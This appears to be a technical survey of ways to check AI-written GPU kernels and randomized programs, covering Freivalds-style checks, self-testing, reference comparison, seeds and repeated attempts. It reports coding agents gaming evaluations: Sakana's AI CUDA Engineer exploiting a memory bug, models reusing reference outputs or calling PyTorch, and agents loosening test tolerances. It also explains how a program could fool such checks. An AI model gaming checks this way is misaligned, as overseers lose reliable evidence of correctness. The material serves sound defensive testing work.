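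Sorting has a fast randomized check as well. One pass confirms that the output is in order, and the tester then has to confirm that it contains the same numbers as the input. Suppose the numbers are non-negative integers smaller than a prime *p*. The tester draws *z* at random from 0 to *p* − 1 and compares

(*z* − *x*₁)(*z* − *x*₂)…(*z* − *x*ₙ)

for the inputs with the same product for the outputs, modulo *p*. If the two lists differ in content, the difference between the products is a nonzero polynomial in *z* of degree less than *n*, so fewer than *n* values of *z* make it zero. For a million numbers and a 61-bit prime, a wrong output passes less than once in a trillion times.

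No check can be much faster than recomputing the result when a task needs only a small, fixed amount of work per number. Turmon and colleagues point out that any reasonable check has to read every entry, so for sums and traces the tester may as well repeat the computation. The same goes for softmax and ReLU, and *Maverick* makes the same point about multiplying a matrix by a single vector. This limitation is mild because running a reference implementation of such tasks takes little compute.

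Long computations with nonlinear steps in the middle are harder to check. Attention multiplies two matrices, applies softmax and multiplies the result by a third matrix. Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, say that nonlinear outputs like this have no algebraic check as a whole that takes little compute, so they recompute the softmax weights. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) checks the last product with normally distributed random numbers and sets the tolerance from honest runs. Checking the products separately requires the intermediate matrices, which fast attention kernels usually avoid storing.

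### Self-testing and self-correction

Freivalds' check judges one output at a time. A *self-tester* estimates how often a program is wrong across all its inputs, by running the program itself on related random inputs. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld developed the method around 1990. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, explains it with a program *P* that should return the remainder of *x* after division by *R*. The tester runs two tests many times, with all additions of outputs taken modulo *R*:

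- the linearity test draws *x*₁ and *x*₂ at random and checks that *P*(*x*₁ + *x*₂) = *P*(*x*₁) + *P*(*x*₂), and
- the neighbour test draws *z* at random and checks that *P*(*z* + 1) = *P*(*z*) + 1.

A program that always returns zero passes every linearity test but fails every neighbour test. Because *z* is random, a program cannot pass the neighbour test by storing a few known values.

The linearity test has a proved error bound. In the simplest case, *f* takes a string of bits and returns one bit, and addition is modulo 2 in each position. *Linearity Testing*, a set of lecture notes, proves that if the test rejects *f* with probability δ, then some linear function agrees with *f* on all but a fraction of at most 9δ/2 of the inputs. For example, if 1 per cent of random pairs fail, *f* agrees with a linear function on at least 95.5 per cent of inputs. According to the notes, a proof using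 Fourier analysis removes the factor of 9/2, which raises this to 99 per cent. The theorem doesn't identify the linear function, which could be zero, so the anchor is still necessary.

Warmbrand gives the full constants for multiplication modulo *R*. The tester chooses an error probability β and runs 1,152 ln(4/β) linearity tests and 32 ln(4/β) neighbour tests. The program fails if more than 1/144 of the linearity tests or more than 1/4 of the neighbour tests fail. With probability at least 1 − β, a program that is wrong on at most 1/864 of inputs passes, and one that is wrong on at least 1/16 fails. There is no guarantee for programs with error rates in between.

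With β at one in a million, this takes about 53,500 runs of the program. Comparing the program with a trusted reference on 215 random inputs is enough to expose an error rate of 1/16 with the same confidence. Self-testing is therefore worthwhile mainly when there is no trusted reference or the reference is extremely slow.

A program *P* that passes can still be wrong on the input the user cares about. A *self-corrector* deals with this by repeatedly splitting that input *x* into a random *x*₁ and *x*₂ = *x* − *x*₁, computing *P*(*x*₁) + *P*(*x*₂), and returning the most common sum. Each part on its own is uniformly random, whatever *x* is, so if *P* is wrong on at most a fifth of inputs, each sum is wrong at most two fifths of the time. Over many random splits, the most common sum is almost certainly right.

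The same trick makes special cases for benchmark inputs useless, because the program receives only *x*₁ and *x*₂, not *x*. But it is far too slow for a kernel in everyday use. For modular multiplication, reducing the error probability to one in a million takes about 660 runs per answer.

### Self-testing with real numbers

*Self Testing / Correcting for Polynomials and for Approximate Functions* (Gemmell, Lipton and colleagues, 1991) extended these methods beyond linear functions and exact results. *Checking approximate computations over the reals* (Ar, Blum and colleagues, 1993) gave approximate checkers for matrix products, linear equations, inverses and determinants. Funda Ergün, Ravi Kumar and Ronitt Rubinfeld later studied approximate polynomials and other functional equations.

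Ar and colleagues explain why real numbers make the problem harder. Modulo *m*, adding a fixed number to a uniformly random one gives another uniformly random number, which hides *x* from the program. The real numbers have no distribution with this property that a tester could sample from. Adding a small random number to *x* leaves *x* easy to recognise, and adding a huge one rounds away its digits. The output may also be very sensitive to small changes in the input, so a correct program can break a relation by a wide margin.

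Small violations of additivity at least don't build up. If a program *P* keeps *P*(*x* + *y*) within δ of *P*(*x*) + *P*(*y*) for all real *x* and *y*, then *P* is within δ of an exactly additive function everywhere. Setting *y* = *x* shows that *P*(2*x*)/2 is within δ/2 of *P*(*x*). By the same argument, *P*(4*x*)/4 is within δ/4 of *P*(2*x*)/2, and so on. The sequence converges to a limit that is at most δ/2 + δ/4 + … = δ away from *P*(*x*). The limit is exactly additive because the violation at 2ᵐ*x* and 2ᵐ*y* is at most δ, and dividing it by 2ᵐ takes it to zero as *m* grows.

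However, a tester can only sample pairs, and floating-point numbers have a limited range. The allowed error must also grow with the size of the inputs, as relative tolerances do. If all the correct outputs are smaller than δ, the zero program passes again.

### Known challenges and programs with memory

Freivalds' theorem requires the tester to draw *r* after the program has fixed its output. A program with access to *r* before then can compute *v* = *A*(*Br*) and return any matrix *C* with *Cr* = *v*, which passes every time. The easiest choice is a matrix of zeros except for one column, which is *v* divided by the matching entry of *r*. For the 2 × 2 example and *r* = (1, 1), this matrix has rows (11, 0) and (13, 0). Computing it takes about 2*n*² multiplications instead of *n*³, so the program runs much faster than one that multiplies *A* and *B*.

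Alpay and Başaran demonstrated the weakness on a GPU. They wanted anyone to be able to repeat their checks, so they published the seed that generated *r*. An adversary who knew the seed could change a product by 50 per cent of its norm without being caught. Alpay and Başaran solved this by deriving *r* from a hash of the output, so that any change to the output also changes *r*.

An agent could still try one wrong output after another until the hash produced a vector that missed the error. If each round misses it with probability 1/2, the agent would need about a thousand attempts to beat a ten-round check, so a check based on a hash needs many more rounds. A tester who runs the check live can instead draw *r* from a fresh source of randomness that the program cannot read. If a test script sets a fixed seed at the start and later draws *r* from the same generator, the program can predict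 *r*.

The output also has to stay fixed. A kernel can return a reference to memory it still controls and change the contents later. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* classifies kernels that return a shared buffer as wrong under any tolerance. Such a kernel can pass a metamorphic test by accident. If the second call overwrites the first call's output, an equality test on the two outputs compares the buffer with itself. The tester should wait for the GPU to finish and copy each output to separate memory before making another call or drawing *r*.

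Self-testing and metamorphic testing need a further assumption, which is that the program keeps no memory between calls. The theorems are about functions, whose output depends only on the current input. A program with memory can satisfy the relations without computing anything. For the remainder task, it could store its earlier inputs and outputs and follow three rules:

1. If the new input is one more than an earlier input, return the earlier output plus 1.
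2. If it is the sum of two earlier inputs, return the sum of their outputs.
3. Otherwise, return 0.

This program never divides, but it passes essentially every linearity and neighbour test if the tester makes the related calls in the order given above. Batching the related inputs has the same weakness, because the program can compare them directly.

The tester can enforce the assumption by running every call in a fresh process, with no access to files or GPU memory left by earlier calls. This rules out the long-lived process that FlashInfer-Bench uses by default for speed. Mixing the related calls with thousands of unrelated ones would slow the matching but not prevent it, and the theorems would still not apply. Freivalds' check doesn't need this isolation, because the tester does the rest of the arithmetic after the program returns its output.

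## Differential testing against a reference implementation

Differential testing suits more tasks than the fast checks in the previous section. The tester gives the same inputs to two or more programs that should do the same thing and investigates any difference. William McKeeman described the method in 1998 in *Differential Testing for Software*. He gave automatically generated C programs to several C compilers and looked for cases where the results differed or a compiler crashed.

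The tester can compare a candidate with a trusted reference and count any difference against the candidate. KernelBench does this, with PyTorch as the reference. The tester can also compare several versions without trusting any of them, but a difference then shows only that at least one version is wrong.

### Why the reference should use more precision

The difference between the outputs of two FP32 programs includes the rounding errors of both. *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels* (Martínez and Sorensen, 2026) gives an example from KernelBench's matrix-vector task, where each output is a sum of about a million products. A textbook kernel that adds the products from left to right failed the test because its output differed from PyTorch's by up to 53.5.

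They describe the outputs as of order one, which is hard to reconcile with KernelBench's usual inputs between 0 and 1. About a million products averaging 1/4 add up to about 262,000. The difference would then be only 0.02 per cent, or twice the tolerance of 10⁻⁴.

Martínez and Sorensen say it isn't obvious in advance which program is closer to the true result. When they switched the kernel to Kahan summation, which carries each rounding error into the next addition, its difference from PyTorch's answer fell to about 0.03, which suggests that PyTorch's answer was the more accurate one. An FP64 reference would have shown this directly. Its unit roundoff is 2⁻⁵³, about 500 million times smaller than FP32's, so almost all of a candidate's difference from it is the candidate's own error. Veit recommends an FP64 reference wherever the extra computation is reasonable, and Sarkar's tests of kernels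 at awkward sizes used one.

When the reference and the candidate use different number formats, the tester should round the inputs to the candidate's format before passing them to the reference. Otherwise, the comparison counts that rounding as the candidate's error. The tester should also convert the reference's output to the candidate's format before comparing. For example, e⁸⁹ is about 4.5 × 10³⁸, which fits in FP64 but overflows in FP32, so the correct FP32 result is infinity.

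An unstable algorithm can be inaccurate even in FP64. For example, the variance formula E[X²] − E[X]² fails once the mean is about 100 million times the spread, so Veit asks for a stable algorithm as well as higher precision.

### What the reference leaves undecided

A more precise reference doesn't help when implementations follow different conventions. Veit describes a large differential test by Wen and colleagues, who ran 87,840 variants of machine-learning models on chips from five vendors. Outputs from AMD's chip agreed with those from an NVIDIA chip for 99.8 per cent of the models, but outputs from Apple's agreed for only 85.9 per cent. When a program divided a positive integer by zero, NVIDIA's chip returned 2³² − 1, Apple's returned 0, and AMD's returned one more than the number being divided. In about 1,700 cases, AMD's chip accepted an out-of-bounds array index, while NVIDIA's and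 Intel's reported an error.

The specification has to define what should happen in such cases. If the candidate will replace a function in an existing library, that library's conventions are usually part of the specification. For instance, a textbook may define the variance of *n* numbers by dividing by *n*, while PyTorch's `var` function divides by *n* − 1 by default. The tester can then check conventions against the library and accuracy against an FP64 version that follows the same conventions. But the library may also have bugs. Wen and colleagues found one faulty operation on the NVIDIA chip they used as their baseline.

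The permitted precision is also part of the specification. Martínez and Sorensen found five matrix-product kernels that failed at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ but passed at 10⁻³. The kernels were written in Triton, a GPU programming language which multiplies in the shortened TF32 format by default on recent NVIDIA GPUs. Changing one setting to require full FP32 made all five pass at 10⁻⁴. Comparison with an FP64 reference can show how much error TF32 introduces, but someone still has to decide whether the task allows it.

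### How the reference's answer reaches the candidate

A candidate with access to the reference can pass without computing anything itself. Stanford Scaling Intelligence lists several ways models have done this on KernelBench. Some programs call PyTorch or cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix library, instead of their own kernel. Others contain a new kernel but never call it. A program can also try its own kernel and fall back on PyTorch whenever that kernel fails.

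These programs return correct outputs, so an oracle that checks only outputs should accept them. They make a model appear to solve more tasks than it does, but they are rarely much faster than the reference because they run the same library code.

Reused memory is a more serious problem because it lets a kernel that does nothing pass, and such a kernel looks extremely fast. PyTorch keeps the GPU memory that a program releases and gives it out again without clearing it. Suppose a test script contains these lines:

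```
expected = copy_to_main_memory(reference(x))
output = candidate(x)
compare(output, expected)
```

After the first line, the script no longer uses the copy of the answer on the GPU, so PyTorch marks that block of memory as free. If the candidate then allocates an uncleared block of the same size, it may receive this one, which still contains the right answer. The candidate can then return the block unchanged and pass at any tolerance.

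This exploit can arise by accident. A kernel with a bug that leaves half of its outputs unwritten would also pass, and it would probably run faster than a correct kernel, so a search that selects for speed would keep it.

METR removed one such result from its KernelBench study after inspecting a solution that ran far too fast. The researchers believe PyTorch's `empty` function, which allocates memory without clearing it, returned the block that still held the reference's answer.

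Comparing a kernel's running time with the hardware's limits can expose the most extreme cases. Stanford Scaling Intelligence gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in BF16, which takes about 137 billion operations. An NVIDIA H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion per second, so a time below 0.138 milliseconds is a sign that something is wrong. But a kernel that normally reaches 60 per cent of the peak could skip a third of the work and still stay within the limit.

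### The AI CUDA Engineer

The best-known case of a leaking reference involved the Japanese company Sakana AI. In February 2025 it announced a system that translates PyTorch code into CUDA, NVIDIA's language for GPU programs, then improves the kernels by evolutionary search. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad et al., 2025) reported speedups of up to 381-fold for instance normalisation and 147-fold for a product of lower triangular matrices, though the median over all 250 tasks was only 1.34-fold.

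Sakana AI already knew that its AI CUDA Engineer could cheat. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) reports that the company had thrown out some early results because the system had reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run.

Outsiders then tested the published kernels and could not confirm the speedups. In a statement Halfacree quotes in an update of 24 February, Sakana AI said the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The company said the system could also exploit weaknesses in the benchmark's tasks. It apologised, said it had made its test code more robust, and promised a revised paper.

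A few false results have little effect on a median, but in a search over thousands of kernels, false results are most likely to appear among the largest speedups.

Sakana AI had also published an archive of about 30,000 kernels, and later researchers did not rely on its correctness labels alone. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares new kernels with the archive on 59 tasks. For each task, the researchers reviewed the fastest kernel that the archive listed as correct. If it gamed the test or only called PyTorch, they rejected it and reviewed the next fastest.

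### robust-kbench

In September 2025, Lange and colleagues published robust-kbench, a benchmark meant to close such loopholes. Their average speedup fell from 3.13 to 1.49 (see the section on test inputs) because they excluded 88 of 200 KernelBench tasks. Most of these had failed the check for slow reference programs, so the fall does not measure how much of the speedup came from wrong kernels.

One example is a kernel that multiplies a diagonal matrix by an ordinary one, which only requires multiplying each row of the ordinary matrix by a single number. The kernel ran 51 times as fast as the PyTorch reference, which did not use this shortcut. The shortcut is legitimate. The reference is good for checking the kernel's output but is a poor baseline for measuring its speed.

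A benchmark can avoid this by checking correctness against a slow, precise program and measuring speed against the fastest available program. Agarwal and colleagues similarly report each speedup against the fastest of three baselines.

KernelBench tests each kernel with one input configuration, whereas robust-kbench varies the inputs and initial weights. Robust-kbench also covers gradients, which training requires. On its tasks, the best forward-pass kernels were up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch.

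Lange and colleagues also had language models read each kernel and predict whether it was correct, so that only the most promising went on to the GPU tests. They tuned a separate prompt for each kind of error, using 30 kernels, half of them correct. With these prompts, the models were right about compilation errors 82 per cent of the time, memory errors 80 per cent and numerical errors 73 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. That is good enough to save GPU time, but a kernel that passes this screening still needs a proper test.

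### Keeping the two programs apart

The safest precaution is to compute the reference outputs in a separate process and store them where the candidate cannot read them. The benchmark by Lin and colleagues, for example, runs submissions in an isolated subprocess. Isolation stops a candidate from reading the answer, but the candidate can still recompute it if PyTorch is available. The tester can remove the relevant library functions to prevent this, or record which GPU kernels run to detect it. Searching the source code is less reliable, because a program can contain a genuine kernel and never use its result.

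If the candidate and the reference implementation have to share a process, the candidate should run first, before the reference's output exists. Martínez and Sorensen report that the developers of Kevin, a language model for writing CUDA kernels, switched to this order after the model had reused the reference's output.

If the candidate runs first, it can also alter the inputs before the reference runs. Martínez and Sorensen point out that KernelBench has no guard against this. A matrix-product kernel could overwrite both matrices with zeros and return zeros. The reference would then multiply the zeroed matrices and get the same result. Each program therefore needs its own copy of the inputs, made from an original that the candidate cannot change.

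The tester should also fill the output memory with a sentinel, a value that shows which entries the candidate never wrote. NaN works well because it fails at every tolerance, provided the comparison treats NaN as an error. This check would have caught the softmax kernel that wrote only 0.3 per cent of its output. If the correct output can contain NaN, the tester can run the candidate twice with different sentinels and look for entries that still hold the sentinel after both runs.

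Many candidates allocate their own output, so the tester can't fill it in advance. The tester can instead allocate blocks of the same size, fill them with the sentinel and release them just before the call. Alternatively, the specification can require every kernel to write into a block the tester supplies.

Agarwal and colleagues instead compare the share of nonzero entries in the candidate's output with the share in the reference's. This allows for tasks where many entries should be zero. In their product of upper triangular matrices, a correct kernel computed only 50.01 per cent of the entries. But a leaked answer has exactly the right share, so this check can't detect reused memory.

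A candidate could store its answer from one call and return it on the next. Using a new input for each call makes the stored answer wrong. Timed runs need new inputs too, because a timing script often repeats one input hundreds of times. A candidate could compute the result once, pass the correctness check and return the stored result while the clock runs. The tester can generate the inputs before starting the clock and check some of the timed outputs afterwards.

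### Giving both programs the same weights

Many KernelBench tasks include layers with random weights, such as convolutions, and the two programs can agree only if their weights match. Agarwal and colleagues forgot to set the seed before constructing each program, so three correct convolution kernels appeared to have errors of 140 per cent.

A relative error near 141 per cent suggests that the kernel and the reference are using different random weights. Two independent sets of random weights with mean zero usually give outputs of about the same length that point in unrelated directions, so the distance between the outputs is about √2 times their length. A tester who sees an error of this size should check the weights before looking for a bug in the kernel.

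Agarwal and colleagues now set the seed immediately before they construct each program. This works only if both programs create the same layers in the same order, because drawing an extra random number in one of them would change all the later weights. Generating the weights once and passing them to both programs is safer. For recurrent networks that kept a hidden state between calls, METR similarly made that state an explicit input.

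Agarwal and colleagues counted ten measurement errors during their project, some of which hid real speedups. They found four of the ten by running a hand-written kernel, which they knew to be correct, through the full test.

### Comparing two samplers

For samplers, a differential test compares the two programs' distributions, using the two-sample tests described earlier. The reference adds noise of its own, but the tester can reduce this by taking more draws from it. With *n* draws from the candidate and *m* from the reference, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov limit at the 5 per cent level is about

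1.36 · √(1/*n* + 1/*m*).

With 10,000 draws from the candidate, raising the reference's draws from 10,000 to 100,000 lowers the limit from 0.0192 to 0.0143. This is close to the limit of 0.0136 for a known distribution.

A leak is easy to miss in such a test. If a candidate returned the reference's own draws from reused memory, the gap would be exactly 0. Two correct, independent samplers with 10,000 draws each have an average gap of about 0.012. The tester should run the samplers in separate processes with different seeds and also reject gaps that are too small.

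The comparison inherits any bug in the reference. NumPy's Wald sampler sometimes returned negative draws for very large means, and a candidate that copied its code would have passed a comparison against it.

### When several versions agree

If no trusted reference exists, a tester may ask several people or models to write the program and accept the majority's answer. Suppose three versions are each wrong on 1 per cent of inputs. At least two are wrong together on 0.03 per cent of inputs if their errors are independent, but on 1 per cent if all three contain the same fault.

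In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a separate, trusted program. Individually, the versions were reliable, since six never failed and the worst failed on about 1 per cent of inputs. But at least two versions failed on 1,255 of the inputs, about ten times as many as independent errors would have produced, and eight versions failed on two of them.

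The students worked separately, so their related mistakes probably came from parts of the problem that were hard for everyone. Language models have more in common than the students did, because they learn from much of the same public code. There is some direct evidence that they take the same shortcuts. In *Omokage*, the comparison of 28 models described under property-based testing, four models exploited the same flaw in the shortest-path test, and five used the same specialised method for linear equations. Programs that share a method can agree on an input where all of them are wrong, but *Omokage* did not measure how often the programs' errors coincided.

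Versions are more likely to share errors if they were all selected by the same weak test. If a ReLU test uses only positive inputs, several of the versions that pass it may return their input unchanged, and these will all give the same wrong output on negative inputs. Even if different models wrote the versions, their remaining errors are concentrated on inputs the test doesn't cover.

Majority votes are no better at settling conventions. In the test by Wen and colleagues, AMD's and Intel's chips returned infinity for some unstable remainders and convolutions where NVIDIA's returned NaN. A vote among the three would favour infinity whether or not the specification requires it.

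Several untrusted versions can still help a tester choose which inputs to check. The tester can run them on millions of inputs and send those on which they disagree to a slow reference or a human expert. Agreement is stronger evidence of correctness when the versions use different algorithms and nobody has selected them with the same tests.

### Proofs in place of comparisons

Martínez and Sorensen argue that no amount of testing is enough against an adversarial model, because a kernel can behave correctly except when its input contains a particular hidden value. They propose that models supply a machine-checked proof with each kernel. Their framework, Kuiper, lets a programmer write a kernel together with a mathematical statement of what it must compute. A verifier checks that the kernel satisfies the statement for every allowed input, and Kuiper then translates the kernel into CUDA.

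Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote most of the code, and a human directed and reviewed the work. They produced verified kernels for all 100 of KernelBench's single-operation tasks. For 14 of them, such as ReLU, the proof covers the exact floating-point output. For the other 86, the proof shows that the kernel would compute the right function in exact arithmetic but doesn't bound the rounding error.

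Either kind of proof would rule out many of the wrong kernels in earlier sections. The blockwise softmax and the hinge loss with its targets on the wrong axis compute the wrong functions, whatever the tolerance. But the variance formula that failed in GPT-5.5's group normalisation is algebraically correct, so a proof that ignores rounding could accept it. The left-to-right sum that differed from PyTorch by 53.5 also satisfies the same specification as the Kahan version. Those 86 tasks therefore still need a numerical test.

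An agent could also take shortcuts in proofs. Kuiper's proof language includes a command, `admit`, that accepts a step without proving it, so the tester has to search for it in the finished code. The agent could also write a specification that is too weak, so Martínez and Sorensen have a human review each one. A specification is usually much shorter than the kernel and often reusable across tasks. They also have to trust the verifier and the compiler, but these are the same for every kernel. Most of the kernels are slower than they could be, since speed was not the priority.

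Early in the project, the agents returned to the shortcuts described above. Some wrote Python programs that only called the PyTorch reference, and others wrote CUDA code that bypassed the verified kernel. In both cases, the proof about the kernel did not apply to the program being tested. Still others wrote test scripts with looser tolerances. Martínez and Sorensen banned these shortcuts in their instructions and required every test to use KernelBench's own evaluation function.

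## Many attempts against the same tests

The error rates in the earlier sections mostly describe testing one program once, but an agent searching for a fast program runs the tests many times. With most models, METR's kernel-writing agent made 300 attempts at each problem, eight at a time. Whenever an attempt finished, the agent sampled one of its existing programs, based on speedup, and started a new attempt from it. The kernels were still getting faster after 200 to 300 attempts, so developers have a reason to allow more.

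### How retries multiply false acceptance

Suppose an agent submits only wrong programs, and each one passes with probability β, independently of the others. All *k* of them fail with probability (1 − β)^*k*, so the probability that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − β)^*k*.

If β is 1 per cent, this comes to 33 per cent after 40 attempts (METR's limit for its most expensive model) and 95 per cent after 300. Keeping the total at 1 per cent over 300 attempts requires a β of about 3 in 100,000. When the total is small, it is close to *k*β, so a tester can estimate the required β by dividing the acceptable total by the number of attempts.

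For statistical faults, a test can reach a β that small with a practical number of samples. The test with 8,400 rolls from the section on samplers misses the loaded die 10 per cent of the time. At the same 5 per cent significance level, about 29,000 rolls would reduce that to 3 in 100,000. But if the test's inputs cannot reveal a fault at all, β is 1, and more draws of the same kind would not lower it.

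The result also depends on whether the agent stops once a program passes. Suppose each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of producing a correct program and a 1 per cent chance of producing a wrong one that passes. If the agent stops at the first program that passes, that program is wrong about 9 per cent of the time (1 in 11), regardless of how many attempts are allowed. Suppose instead that the agent makes all 300 attempts and keeps the fastest program that passed. If the wrong programs are faster because they skip work, the final program is wrong 95 per cent of the time. METR's agent worked in the second way, as searches for fast kernels generally do.

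In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied agents that stop at the first pass. They point out that more attempts can't lower the share of passing programs that are wrong, and they found that this share is higher for weaker models. On HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks with few tests, some weak models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. Tasks that need many attempts also tend to be hard. In the example above, if the chance of a correct program falls from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the first program to pass is wrong 91 per cent of the time.

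Stroebl and colleagues found that when each accepted wrong program carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even if computing was free. Today's models would do much better on these tasks, but the same arithmetic applies to tasks that are hard for them.

### Fixed and fresh seeds

A test that always uses the same seed generates the same inputs and expects the same outputs every time. An agent then gains nothing by resubmitting an unchanged program, but it can store the expected outputs if it learns them, or adjust a wrong program until it happens to pass on those inputs.

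A fixed seed doesn't prevent an agent from retrying a sampler. The agent can add 1 to the seed inside its program, which produces new draws from the same wrong distribution. The loaded die passes the 8,400-roll test one time in ten, so trying 22 such changes gives a 90 per cent chance of finding one that passes. A fresh seed on every run makes stored outputs useless, but the agent can then resubmit the same loaded die unchanged, and 22 submissions also give it a 90 per cent chance of passing at least once.

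Human developers usually fix seeds to stop tests from failing at random. In *To Seed or Not to Seed?*, Dutta, Arunachalam and Misailovic (2022) found 461 tests in 114 machine-learning projects that fail without a fixed seed. They call fixing seeds a "workaround" that makes tests brittle and can hide bugs that only other random numbers would trigger. They tried to make 42 of the tests more reliable in other ways, such as changing the limits, and developers had accepted 19 of these fixes when the study appeared.

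An earlier tool, *FLEX* (Dutta, Shi and Misailovic, 2021), runs a test several times, estimates how often extreme values occur, and sets the limit or the number of reruns to match a chosen confidence level. It proposed fixes for 28 of 35 tests. This works if the current code is correct. If an agent wrote the code, the tester should estimate the limit from a trusted reference, because a wrong program would pass a test whose limit was fitted to its own outputs.

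One argument for fixed seeds is that they let developers repeat a failure. The Tor Project, which develops software for anonymous browsing, makes failures repeatable by printing the seed whenever one of its randomized tests fails. A tester can also show the seed to an agent, as long as no later test uses it.

The best policy combines fresh seeds with a limit on attempts and a separate final test. The agent develops its program against fresh seeds, and every submission, including resubmissions, counts towards the limit. After the agent chooses one program, the tester draws random inputs and runs the final test on it once. A wrong program passes this test with probability at most β, whatever happened during development. A second final run would raise this bound to 2β.

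Here β has to be the highest passing probability of any wrong program that matters, because the agent may have found that program. New seeds also don't widen the range of inputs, so GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel would still pass a final test that draws only positive numbers.

### What an agent learns from a hidden test

If the tester draws new inputs for every attempt, the total probability of a false acceptance across *k* attempts is at most *k*β. This holds even if the agent sees every detail of its failures, because each program is finished before its inputs exist. But some tests take too long to replace for every attempt, such as handwritten cases or reference outputs that take hours to compute. The tester then has to reuse the same hidden inputs, and the amount of feedback the agent gets matters.

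Suppose the agent learns only whether each attempt passed, and stops at the first pass. Then whenever it makes another attempt, all its earlier ones have failed, so only one history of feedback is possible. Apart from the agent's own random choices, which don't depend on the hidden inputs, its *k* programs are therefore equivalent to a list written in advance. Each wrong program on the list passes with probability at most β, so the probability that any wrong program passes is at most *k*β.

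More detailed feedback turns the list into a tree. If the agent sees separate verdicts on ten tests, its first attempt can produce 1,024 different reports, each of which could lead to a different second program. Before the fourth attempt there are about a billion possible histories. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proves that after *b* bits of feedback, the probability of error is at most 2^*b* times what it would be on fresh data. So even if β is one in a billion, with ten verdicts per attempt this bound gives no guarantee by the fourth attempt.

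An honest agent would stay far from this worst case, but some kinds of feedback make it easy to reach. If each report names the first wrong entry and gives its correct value, an agent can copy one value per attempt until it has stored the whole output.

An agent that keeps looking for a faster program after first passing the tests learns more about them. Dwork and colleagues cover this case with SparseValidate, a procedure that answers yes-or-no questions about hidden data and limits how often it gives the rarer answer. In a run of 300 attempts, a pass could come at any attempt, so each pass that the agent can act on multiplies the number of possible histories by up to 300. Two passes multiply it by up to 90,000, and three by up to 27 million.

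A tester can avoid this by keeping the hidden test out of the search. The agent looks for fast kernels using only public tests, and the tester then runs the hidden test on the kernels it finds, starting with the fastest and stopping at the first pass. The 300 kernels are then a fixed list, so the bound of *k*β holds.

### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

Organisers of machine-learning competitions face a similar problem. Participants submit predictions for data whose labels are hidden, see their score on a public leaderboard and use it to improve their next submission. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe how to raise that score without learning anything about the data. A participant submits *k* sets of random guesses for *n* yes-or-no labels, keeps the sets that score above one half, and combines them by majority vote. The combined guess beats chance on the leaderboard by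 an amount proportional to √(*k*/*n*). With 4,000 labels and 400 submissions, it would score about 57 per cent on the leaderboard and 50 per cent on new data.

Their remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set step, such as one percentage point. Otherwise it repeats the old score. Published scores can then improve at most about 100 times, so most submissions reveal only that they were not a clear improvement. By counting possible histories, Blum and Hardt prove that the published best score is very likely to be within about

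(log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3)

of the true one, up to a constant factor. The number of submissions appears only inside the logarithm, so making many more of them has little effect. They also recomputed the leaderboard for 1,785 real submissions to a contest on Kaggle, a competition website, and the Ladder gave almost the same ranking as the ordinary method.

Thresholdout, the reusable holdout by Dwork and colleagues, is for an analyst who has one visible data set and one hidden one. For each question, it compares the average on the visible data with the average on the hidden data. If they agree to within a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the visible average, and the analyst learns only that the two agree. Otherwise, it returns the hidden average with some noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. The number of questions it can answer accurately grows exponentially with the size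 *n* of the hidden set, as long as the analyst overfits no more than about *n*² times.

In a simulation, Dwork and colleagues gave 10,000 hidden examples random labels, so no method could predict them more than 50 per cent of the time. When an analyst used an ordinary hidden set both to help choose 500 variables and to score the result, the reported accuracy was above 63 per cent. With Thresholdout, it stayed within about 4 points of the true accuracy.

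For a coding agent, the visible and hidden tests can serve as the two data sets. Zhao and colleagues use the difference between the two pass rates to measure reward hacking, and a tester could tell the agent only whether that difference is below some threshold. But if the hidden tests are systematically harder, the difference will often be large and soon use up the budget.

The numerical guarantees are much less useful for test suites, because they concern averages over large random samples. With 100 hidden tests and 300 submissions, the Ladder's error term is about 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reducing it to 0.03 would take about a million tests. A tester who can generate a million random inputs might as well generate new ones for each attempt. A high average is also a weak standard for accepting a program, since one that fails on every thousandth input still scores 99.9 per cent.

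Agents that run in parallel and share what they learn should count as one participant, with a single limit on attempts across all their runs. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of hidden data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant controls.

### Reruns and the false-rejection budget

Tests of randomized programs sometimes fail correct code, so people often rerun a failed test and accept the program if any run passes. The table shows how this affects the test with 8,400 rolls.

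| Runs allowed | Fair die fails them all | Loaded die passes at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 27% |
| 10 | about 10⁻¹¹% | 65% |

The reruns eliminate false rejections, but they also remove most of the test's power. The Tor Project's *Improve our handling of stochastic tests* describes a similar trade-off, in which the developers greatly reduced the rate of false failures but also made the tests less useful.

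Requiring two passes in three runs lowers both error rates. The fair die then fails 0.7 per cent of the time, and the loaded die passes 2.8 per cent of the time. Combining all 25,200 rolls into one test reduces the loaded die's pass rate further, to 0.2 per cent, at the same false-rejection rate.

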